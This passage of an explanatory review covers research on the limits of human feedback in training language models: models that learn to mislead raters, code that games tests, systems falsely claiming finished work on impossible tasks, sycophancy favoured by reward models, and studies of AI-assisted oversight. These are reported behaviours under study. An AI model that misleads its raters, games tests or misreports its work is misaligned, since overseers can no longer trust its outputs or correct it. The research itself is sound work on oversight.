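The proportion of correct outputs barely rose. In the first row, raters ended up worse than if they had guessed.

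Training changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the raters' own tests, even though it had no access to them. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, and 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task, made more mistakes than before.

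Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the task and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards probably caused the other models to mislead raters. A probe that had almost perfectly detected a backdoor planted in another model did little better than chance on the models trained on flawed rewards.

The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors. Newer models still sometimes present failed work as finished. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from developers' own reports. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. These figures don't show how much of the behaviour came from training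 on human approval, because developers also train such models on automatic tests.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth, is the best-documented habit that models pick up from raters. Sharma and colleagues analysed the HH-RLHF preferences and found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful.

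Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake than to replies that correct it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions.

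Truthful replies therefore earned a higher reward on most questions. As Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before.

A rater might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because she shares the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, flattery should be worse when users rate replies to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

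They also calculate the smallest change to the reward that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on replies that agree with a false belief. In the simple two-answer example, the penalty would equal the wrong answer's lead, 0.41. But applying it requires a detector that recognises when the user is mistaken, and a model under enough training pressure may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

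In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes a lapse of this kind to giving too much weight to short-term signals of user preferences. The case shows that a developer can release a model with this fault despite its own checks. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings, since nobody outside the company could retrain the model without them. It is also weak evidence about subtler errors, such as plausible wrong answers, which are harder for users to notice than constant praise.

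### What the rater believes

Raters sometimes give the wrong label because they misunderstand what they see. For example, the people who trained the simulated robot hand mistakenly thought it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as feedback on the behaviour the rater believed she saw. The robot would then learn that people like it to grasp the ball.

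In their theory, a rater breaks down what happened into features, and her rating is

the sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it).

Someone who knew a rater's beliefs about what she saw could infer her values from her ratings. Suppose she watches videos of a robot grasping a ball, and gives 5 to a grasp she thinks left the ball intact and 2 to one she thinks damaged it. Grasping is then worth 5 to her and damage −3. But if she believes the robot damaged the ball in every video, a rating of 2 could mean that grasping is worth 5 and damage −3, or that each is worth 1, and more videos of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about what she observes vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can actually occur.

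The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a precise list of the features a person uses. They suggest building an approximate one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but haven't tested this in an experiment. The approach would also require a good model of what people wrongly conclude from a video, which is the knowledge a teacher-predictor would use to copy their mistakes.

A rater who sees everything correctly can still misjudge the learner's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car makes small driving errors, it may go over the edge.

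Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a system can lose in a simple case, where the rater misjudges the value of a single action by δ and the system obeys all her preferences. The system's expected total reward then falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight it gives to each future step compared with the one before. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 can reduce the total by up to 10. In an experiment with people, they also found that changing raters' beliefs about the system's abilities could change the raters' preferences. Developers might therefore get better labels just by telling raters what a system can and can't do.

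### Can better support make feedback reliable?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. An example is deciding whether a large collection of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe.

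Bowkis and colleagues argue in part that training may remove only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose an AI's research reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers catch 80. If training removes those 80, the reports improve, but reviewers will find nothing wrong with them even though 20 mistakes remain. Training could also add new mistakes of the kind that reviewers miss. The reports may also share assumptions, so ten of them could provide much less evidence than they appear to, like one teacher repeating her answer. Later work usually corrects scientific errors, but Bowkis and colleagues think that this may come too late if someone has already released a dangerous system because of a mistaken report.

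They think better rater training, clearer interfaces and structured debate among reviewers are worthwhile but probably insufficient. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues put more hope in improving human judgement. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they want to use the cognitive and social sciences to tackle five weaknesses in human supervision, including bias, limited attention and lack of expertise. Both groups, which include Marie Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, agree that unaided raters won't be enough.

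There is good evidence that more time and more careful checking help on questions that have an answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so human judgement was good enough to expose the errors that raters missed in three minutes. Checking can also take less work if it focuses on the questions most likely to have bad labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of different models' answers to flag suspicious test questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

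AI assistance has a less clear record. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. They chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. The most common answer among three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model's answer was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items only the people were right, so a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, more than the 13% expected if their mistakes were independent.

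No method the researchers tried came close to 78%. They tested many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers based on confidence, but on average even the best rule in each setting did slightly worse than the better of the two sources alone. They also had the AI help raters directly, either by suggesting up to three answers with reasons or by dividing the task into parts and filling in those it was confident about.

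| | Unaided raters | Suggested answers | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that the AI behind the suggestions got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items that the AI behind the divided tasks got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Help made people more accurate where the AI was already right and less accurate where it was wrong. For training, the loss matters more than the gain, because the labels that could have corrected the AI are the ones that got worse. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, but suggested answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps partly because the assistant couldn't search the web. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help.

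None of this tests the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, because Shi and colleagues needed reliable reference answers to score their raters. To get around this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can check but other people can't. Researchers could then give the non-experts different kinds of support and measure how close they come to the experts' answers.
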